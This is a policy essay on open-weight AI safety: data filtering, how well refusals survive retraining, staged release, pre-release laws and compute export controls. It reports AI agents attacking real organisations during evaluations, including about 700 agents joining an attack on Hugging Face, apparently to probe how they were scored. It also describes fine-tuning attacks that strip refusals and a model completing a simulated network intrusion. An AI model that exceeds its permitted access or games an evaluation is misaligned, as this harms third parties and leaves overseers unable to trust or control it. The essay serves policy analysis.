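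The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them. On a test of 1,000 questions, they did well when they were given the summary of a relevant scientific paper. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, stopped the models from using the supplied information. No defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds less danger when a person could find and read the same text. It could still help someone who can find a paper but can't understand it.

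OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous text from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without halving those datasets. The two results may be compatible, because a fact that appears in many papers will probably remain in the data after half of them are removed.

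Filtering looks less promising for preventing hacking. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can limit harmful abilities closely tied to useful ones. Finding a software flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to repair it or attack it. GLM-5.3 also learned some of its cyber skills by practising on tasks, and filtering its training text would not have prevented that.

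The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and deliberately undertrained, and the people who built the defence also carried out the attacks. The results are a good reason to filter biology data in larger models, but they can't prove that a much more capable filtered model would be safe to publish.

### Refusals that survive retraining

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals hard to remove. In a method called TAR, for example, they simulate attacks during training and adjust the model so that its safeguards withstand them.

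Casper and colleagues report that inventors of defences against hostile fine-tuning often say their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but other researchers who test the best ones break them within several hundred. Even a defence that did withstand thousands of steps might add only minutes and tens of dollars to an attack.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the tests easier to compare. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and scored the answers to harmful questions from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, an attack could appear successful even if it ruined the model. When they dropped the condition,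 one model's accuracy on that test fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on them. TAR lowered one model's worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but that model's general ability score had already fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. When Hossain and colleagues trained their own TAR versions of three models, TAR helped one slightly and the other two not at all. Their main experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters, but two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as easy to alter.

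The defences did better against a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. One defence, Booster, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, scores were still at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences tested this way. Such a defence might therefore help a company that accidentally includes a few harmful examples in its own data, but it would barely slow someone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

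A developer whose model scores high on this test should assess the model's dangerous abilities as if its refusals weren't there. A high score doesn't show that the model can help cause a catastrophe, because the test measures compliance and a small model may comply but give useless advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

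### The case for publishing

Open weights have large benefits that supporters of restriction need to take seriously. Much of the evidence about safety exists only because researchers could study the weights. Hossain and colleagues could attack 21 models in ways the developers had not chosen, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could check and extend the work. Casper and colleagues, who want better safeguards, say that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. A company that hosts its model can end such research by closing the researcher's account.

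Open weights also limit a supplier's power over its customers. Several companies can host the same model and compete on price, and customers can instead run it themselves. In 2026 OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service, and an export order suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Neither could have disabled a model running on a business's own computers.

A local copy also gives users stronger privacy than a promise from a cloud provider. A hospital can use the model on patient records without sending them anywhere.

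Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Decoder. A small company under attack may not have time to apply for vetted access to a closed model, and might be refused. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the more general argument that broad access lets more people audit models, find vulnerabilities and do different kinds of safety research.

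The most serious argument for open weights is that restriction could concentrate power, and Casper and colleagues accept that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of it. Nobody can recall published weights, but a society may also find it very hard to take power back from a small group. Someone who considers concentrated power a greater danger than misuse could reasonably prefer to publish a model with some dangerous abilities.

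One country can't stop every release, but that doesn't make any particular release safe. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that enforcing a ban on Chinese open models would be futile, and that countries should prepare for powerful models without safeguards. Preparation is sensible whatever the rules are, and a developer that delays publication leaves more time for it.

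### Which benefits need the weights

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) agree that open source has done much more good than harm so far. But they argue that some future models will be too risky to publish, at least at first, and that developers could pursue three aims of open-sourcing in other ways: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI.

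They suggest giving outside researchers and auditors access suited to their work. This could provide much of what open weights offer, along with company records that the weights don't contain. But a company can choose friendly researchers or withdraw access from critical ones, so someone outside the company would need to select at least some of the researchers.

Seger and colleagues suggest speeding up progress through secure collaborations and access designed for people who build on a model. A hosted service is enough for adding a model to an app, but it is a poor substitute for the weights when someone wants to try an unusual training method.

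To spread control more widely, they suggest involving more people in developing, evaluating and governing AI, with democratic oversight of the main decisions. This would share control of AI as well as its use, which publishing weights alone doesn't do. But the access programmes of 2026 gave ordinary users almost no say. Until that changes, publishing weights remains the more reliable way to limit a company's power over its users.

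Privacy and independence from a supplier don't fit neatly under these three aims, and both often require a local copy, though perhaps not of the most dangerous model. A hospital summarising patient notes probably doesn't need a model that can break into a company network. Publishing less dangerous models would preserve much of the benefit, except for people whose work needs the strongest abilities.

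Seger and colleagues also reject the usual comparison with open-source software, where making code public tends to help defenders more than attackers. Flaws in a large model take a lot of time and money to study and are often hard to fix. Seger and colleagues may be too pessimistic about hacking, because defenders can also use a published model to repair ordinary software, but their argument is stronger for biological weapons.

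### Access first and weights later

A developer can host a model for a while before deciding whether to publish its weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes structured access and staged release among the ways to reduce risk. It also recommends that developers check the main risks again before each major stage and stop if a risk is unacceptable. For open weights, this means publishing only after a period of structured access without serious trouble.

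A period of restricted access can reveal uses that nobody predicted, and it gives defenders time to prepare. It provides much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. A model that causes one serious incident a year on average still has a 61% chance of going six months without one.

A period without observed misuse can also be misleading, because the developer's filters on the hosted model may be stopping attacks that would succeed after publication. An attacker who expects the weights next month also has no reason to risk being caught on the hosted version. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using a fine-tuning service as a step towards release would usually not want to restrict the training data, so that it can observe realistic misuse. Leaving the data unrestricted would make the trial more informative but also riskier, and the developer would still not see attacks from people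 waiting for the weights.

Some technical methods offer a compromise between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A developer could give users part of the model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers, although attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small. It could tie the model to approved hardware, which would require special equipment. It could also encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and even the small *Deep Ignorance* models were about a hundred times larger.

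In 2026, two Chinese developers hosted their models before publishing the weights. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was fairly close to a staged release, but two weeks is a short time to find and fix software flaws.

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. Ten days of use would have given Moonshot very little evidence about serious misuse, because even a model that caused one serious incident a year on average would have a 97% chance of causing none in that time.

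### What developers of open models have shown

Casper and colleagues reviewed the safety documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, one from each developer. Six developers mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing a version of its model that it had altered to be dangerous. None reported training its model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing copies. Some may have done more than they reported. The review stops in October 2025, so it doesn't show what the developers of GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro or Mistral Large 4 did before release.

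Important evidence on Kimi K3 came from two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, which published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights. The Decoder reports that they tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading US models did so in 20 cases. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

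The browser test suggests that K3 was well behind the most dangerous models, but the network test is evidence that it could carry out a whole attack. K3 made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access and told it to attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

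These tests leave much of the worst-case question unanswered. The Decoder's account doesn't mention the agencies training a version to be more dangerous, and a cyber test can't show whether a model would help someone make a biological virus. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the agencies ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted, which made their overall estimate of its ability less certain.

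Moonshot has since published the weights and a technical report. Before the release, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* said that the report would describe the model's architecture, training and evaluation. To meet the 2023 requirement, Moonshot would have to show what happened when skilled people tried to make K3 dangerous, and explain why attackers with more time would not do much better. An evaluation of how well K3 writes code or solves mathematics problems would not be enough.

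By that standard, gpt-oss comes closest to meeting the requirement but falls short. OpenAI tested the right kind of claim and published enough detail for critics to challenge it. But it covered only two kinds of danger and gave no probability of catastrophic harm. It also chose the tests, set the limit and made the final decision itself.

Z.ai's delay was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how much risk remained when it ended. The government tests of K3 were more independent than OpenAI's, but they left out biology and found that the model could sometimes complete an attack. None of these three releases came with the proof of minimal risk that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. That proof would be easiest to give for a model whose dangerous abilities stay weak even after hostile training. GLM-5.3's reported success with the Firefox exploits suggests that the strongest open models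 are already too capable in cybersecurity to fit that description.

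## Laws and review before release

A government that wants proof from AI developers has several options, which vary widely in strength. Under a disclosure law, a developer publishes its safety policy and test results but decides for itself when to release the model. An audit law adds an independent examiner. In a pre-release review, officials test the model before customers get it, and the developer's participation may be voluntary or mandatory. A power to block lets a regulator or judge stop a release that looks too dangerous. If the law requires advance approval, the developer can't release the model until someone accepts its evidence.

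Only a requirement for approval before release puts the whole burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a study is too small to show whether a model exceeds the risk limit. If the government has to justify blocking the model, it may fail because the danger is unproven, and the developer can then release it. But if the developer needs a regulator's approval, the regulator can withhold it until a larger study answers the question.

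A measure's force also depends on what triggers the duty, what happens when the reviewer is late and how large the penalty is.

### Disclosure laws in the states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and no official has to review the evidence before release. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

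*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains SB 53 as a response to a dilemma about evidence. A government that acts too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Under the law, companies therefore design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The disclosures should help lawmakers write better rules later. But a company could faithfully follow its own permissive framework and still release a dangerous model.

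New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and Ziosi counts the Illinois framework among those that SB 53 inspired.

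Two California bills from 2025 deal with outside auditors. As first written, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so the bill did not require developers to prove anything about a model's risk before releasing it. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct.

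### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring proof. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

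A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories commit to releasing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, and they send their reasons to the European Commission's AI Office. Release therefore depends on a kind of proof, but the company sets the risk limit, gathers the evidence and judges the result. The AI Office doesn't have to agree before the model goes on sale.

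Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. A recall works only while the developer still controls the model. It can't retrieve published weights, so in that case a fine mainly deters the developer's next release.

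None of these US or European laws requires an outside body to accept proof that a model's risk is minimal before the model is released. The EU's code is closest to the 2023 proposal because its signatories commit to reaching a conclusion about a model's risk before releasing it.

### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides with the help of a classified benchmark for cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, the early users whom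 officials help to choose.

A bad test result has no automatic consequence. The order says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule, and a developer that does take part can release its model after 30 days even if the testers want longer. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus might not qualify for review.

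The 30-day review was a compromise. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, says that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days is plenty for running existing tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished AISI's hardest cyber range in less than a day. It is too short to run a large laboratory trial with novices or to build a new test, since AISI took five months to build that range.

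Although the order presents participation as voluntary, a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) argues that it could become close to compulsory, because a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That pressure might get most large US developers to cooperate, but it gives the public little assurance, because officials can apply it unevenly and outsiders can't tell what a company had to show.

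The administration finished the detailed framework in early August, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September, CBS News found that the White House had still not published it. Because the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether a model passed or what passing means.

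*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models. It also notes that open models were not yet as capable as the top US ones. A threshold based on ability would leave out weaker models anyway, so the exemption would matter only once an open model became capable enough to cross it. If the report is right, the review leaves out the one kind of release that a developer can't reverse, and for which the 2023 proposal asked for proof.

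There is a practical case for the exemption. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. A review that covered only American open models might push users towards Chinese ones. But US companies also publish weights, and the government could have invited those companies to take part on the same terms as other developers.

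### Promises in a close race

Where neither state law nor EU rules require more, a developer's restraint depends on its own promises. Anthropic's chief executive warns in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Suppose two companies would both rather delay a risky model than both rush it out. A company that delays alone loses customers to the other, and one that rushes while its rival waits does best of all. Each then has a reason to rush, even though both would prefer that neither did.

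A delay matters more when competitors are close behind. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a 13-week lead.

Company policies account for this problem. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

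Each exception makes sense for the company that wrote it, because a careful company may achieve little by holding back alone if a careless rival has already created the danger. Together, though, the exceptions make every company's promises depend on the least careful developer. If one company lowers its safeguards, a second may lower its own in response, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same.

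Voluntary restraint has had some value. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and twice paused training in 2026. Only two weeks after selling shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it would postpone the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. These decisions cost money and are good evidence that companies can sometimes hold back under pressure. We can't tell from them whether the same companies would do so next year, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

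Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and rivals copy it to attract recruits and customers. Amodei tells new employees that they should tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this can work but objects that Anthropic also races to build more powerful models, which pushes others to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Imitation could therefore spread a practice across the industry without making it strict enough.

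The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. That is the best argument for a law, since a law can bind a company that would otherwise break them.

### Proposals in Congress

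The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is mainly a disclosure and audit bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Large developers would publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and report safety incidents. The very largest would also hire independent verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their governance and safeguards continually. Licensing should keep out some verifiers who would approve anything, but a company that chooses and pays its own verifier can still favour a lenient one.

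In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the tests.

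Anthropic has circulated its own draft. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for legal authority to block dangerous models, with penalties based on a company's global revenue that increase with repeated violations. Quartz (2026) reports that this framework covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

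The draft bill that followed would make it hard to block a model. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the model must pose a foreseeable and imminent danger that could cost over $1 billion or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours. Only Commerce could then act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

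Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) also describes the risk as imminent. The harm need not be enormous, but its cause has to be on the list. The draft would not cover a model that helped someone repeat the 1995 nerve-agent attack in Tokyo, because nerve agents are chemical weapons, which are not on the list. Even for the listed causes, it would be hard to convince a judge that the harm is imminent. Evaluators rarely know whether someone is about to use a new model in an attack. A judge might also consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic too remote, even if the pandemic would kill 10 million people, which makes the average toll 10,000 deaths.

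A judge gives companies worthwhile protection from an official who wants to punish a political opponent or favour a competitor. But the draft requires the government to prove danger, whereas the 2023 proposal put the burden of proof on companies. The process could also be too slow for published weights. If an evaluator reported a risk on the third day after publication and a judge agreed within a week, people could already have made thousands of copies.

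The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer to requiring approval in advance. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing or substantially modifying it, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and could extend it by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

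This bill covers biology, which the June order leaves out. It also covers updates, so a developer couldn't avoid review by improving a model under its old name. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is probably true for biological weapons, where a realistic test may contain dangerous information. But an intelligence agency has a conflict of interest, because it may have a use for flaws that a model finds in foreign software. A second reviewer without this conflict would make the agency's decisions easier to trust.

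Amodei went beyond Anthropic's own draft on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. According to Diario TI's summary of his proposals, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop models whose abilities passed set thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for those thresholds, so it is not yet possible to judge how strict the proposal is.

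| Measure | What triggers it | Who can stop a release | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Release of a frontier model | The developer | Release needs no review |
| EU AI Act and code | Release of a model with systemic risk | The developer at first, and the Commission afterwards | Release doesn't wait |
| US order of 2 June | The developer's choice to take part | The developer | Release can go ahead after 30 days |
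| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk of major harm | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The model stays available until the judge acts |
| Senate draft | Release of a highly capable model | The government, subject to a court challenge | Senators were still negotiating its powers |
| American AI Security Act | Release or substantial modification | The NSA, through its recommendations | Release can go ahead after the deadline |
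| Amodei's proposals | Training, internal use or release | A regulator | An agency could extend some waiting periods |

Critics say even the strongest of these is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites AI safety experts who think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would remove the need to measure small risks, but lawmakers would still need a test to decide which models it covers.

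### When the reviewer runs out of time

A deadline that favours the developer can undermine a compulsory review. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, criticises one proposal in which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would evaluate every frontier model but could not block any. Developers could release a model if CAISI didn't finish on time, so the rule's effect would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to meet its deadlines.

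Suppose five companies each release six covered models or major updates a year, and each review takes one team 45 days. One team can finish about eight reviews a year, so about 22 of the 30 models would reach the public without a completed review. Four teams could finish about 32, just enough if the models arrived evenly. If several companies released models in the same month, as rivals often do, some reviews would still miss the deadline.

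If release had to wait for approval, the same shortage would hold back the 22 models, including many harmless ones. Developers would complain and might get the government to hire more reviewers. Under the other rule, unreviewed models would go on sale and people might not notice. An administration that disliked regulation could then weaken the law just by leaving reviewer posts empty.

As a compromise, if the reviewer was late, the developer could offer a hosted model with strong safeguards but could not publish the weights until the review was complete. The developer could usually reverse a mistake with a hosted model. The American AI Security Act could adopt this rule without changing its 30-day period, though the government's delays would mostly burden developers of open models.

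The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government team could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. That seems right while the number stays this low. If dozens of companies could train dangerous models, the government would probably need licensed assessors as well.

### Federal floor or federal ceiling

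Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate about whether such a law should override state rules. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, but that several would-be leaders on AI are already arguing over which committees should handle it.

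The FRONTIER Act's original text would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. She had not released the full text, and Lau and colleagues say Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws, but Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

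Industry groups reasonably object to 50 different sets of state rules. Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, told the panel that conflicting requirements cost small companies most and could lead some to leave states with strict rules. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year limit on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection is strong for dangerous models, because open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones within months.

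Schruers's argument works better for definitions and paperwork than for proof of safety. A company releases the same model nationwide, so if any large state required approval before release, the company would have to produce the evidence once and could then use it in every state. If federal law barred states from requiring more than disclosure, no state could try this. But a strict state would also be deciding for people in other states, who didn't elect its government, and that is a good reason for Congress to set the standard itself.

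### Harm before anyone releases the model

Most of these duties begin when a developer prepares to release a model. The incidents of 2026 show that this can be too late. OpenAI's agents, using an unreleased model, attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, and it reported another hacking incident in September.

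Even a perfect review before release would have come after all of these incidents. It might still have helped indirectly, because a company that expects to show inspectors its incident logs has more reason to secure its tests, but that is weak protection for the organisations that are attacked.

Some rules written with such incidents in mind would not cover them either. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day, which is more than a third of daily revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others,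 and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach meets neither condition.

California's definition has a similar gap. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. The other incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The exception for tests is useful because developers should be able to provoke bad behaviour in a sealed environment without filing a report each time. It would be better to limit the exception to tests whose effects stay inside that environment. Developers would then have to report a model that attacked a real company during a test, but not one that attacked a simulated company.

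One requirement in SB 53 also covers models that haven't been released. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This gives officials some information about unreleased models, but it doesn't let them stop a company from using one. The EU's Act mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, although signatories of the code agree to assess risks during development as well.

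Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, starts using it internally the same day and plans to give it to outside partners on 1 July. Under the US voluntary scheme, the government might not see the model until 1 June. By then, employees could have spent three months using it to write software, run experiments and help train its successor. If the model attacked another company's servers or someone stole its weights in April, a review in June would be too late to prevent it.

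Amodei would therefore require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using one internally. He also wants an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build future ones, except for safety work. Anthropic plans to test a wait of only 14 days. If a company normally replaced its models every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 12% of that time and a 90-day wait 75%, so the longer rule would probably be much harder for one company to adopt alone. The exception for safety work could become a large loophole, because research into making models follow instructions often makes them more useful too.

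Requiring review earlier, before training starts, has its own problems. There is no model to test yet, so a regulator can judge only the developer's forecasts, its security and the sandbox where the model will run. Companies also train many models that they never release, and a full review of each would overwhelm a small agency. A regulator could instead copy the stages of OpenAI's internal safety reviews, asking for proof of containment before a large training run and for more evidence each time access widens.

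Rules on internal use are also harder to enforce. Anyone can see a product launch, but a regulator needs records or people inside the company to learn that it has started using a new model. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors get in some countries. These evaluators could notice a risky experiment before it led to an incident. They would need the right to report concerns directly to the regulator, because a company that could dismiss evaluators or edit their reports would still control what the government learned.

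## Enforcement through exports, computing power and borders

A law that makes developers prove minimal risk works only on companies the government can find and punish. If the United States required approval before release, a company whose model would not be approved could publish it anyway and pay the fine, or move to a country without such a law. A company that had never operated in the United States could publish the weights of a similar model, and Americans could download them the same day. A fine tied to worldwide revenue might deter a company from breaking the law at home, but it would do little to stop a company from leaving and nothing to stop foreign companies from publishing weights.

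Governments can also intervene at points outside the developer's own organisation. A developer needs its own chips or chips rented from a data centre. Published weights usually spread from a website, and the developer of a hosted model can cut off foreign users' access to it.

### Chips

Chips are easier to control than software. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, points out that officials can track physical goods by serial number, inspect where buyers keep them, and visit to see how they use them.

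According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), US rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to send them anywhere for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

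The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules in January 2026 by ending the presumption that officials would refuse licences to send certain chips to China and Macau. Officials now decide case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped for use in the United States. They also require the recipient to screen its own customers so that prohibited companies can't use the chips remotely.

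A licensing system for chip exports can reveal a large purchase by a named buyer, and refusing a license can make a training run slower and more expensive. The system misses smuggled chips, chips the buyer already has and chips that China makes for itself. Officials also can't tell from an order whether the buyer will train a model to forecast weather or to break into networks. US chip controls may have slowed Chinese companies, but those companies still developed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

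### Renting computing power

A company that can't buy chips can rent time on someone else's. Know-your-customer rules for computing would make the data centre check who is renting. A full scheme has four steps:

1. The provider measures the job. Small jobs go ahead unchecked, and a job above a set size triggers the remaining steps.
2. The provider establishes who the customer is, including who owns the company and whether it is renting for someone else.
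3. The provider reports the job to the government if the customer or the purpose meets the criteria for concern.
4. The provider refuses the job, or stops it, if the customer won't answer or officials object.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their real owners, and to make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer they learned was training a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. A 2023 executive order by President Biden had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for such models. Under the proposal, Commerce could also have ordered providers to restrict or close accounts.

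Commerce had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require training reports, but the identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump had signed in 2021. If the scheme had taken effect, officials could have learned from it that a foreign company was training a frontier model on American machines. It would not have covered American customers, customers of foreign providers, or smaller models that are still dangerous.

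BIS took a different approach in its rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

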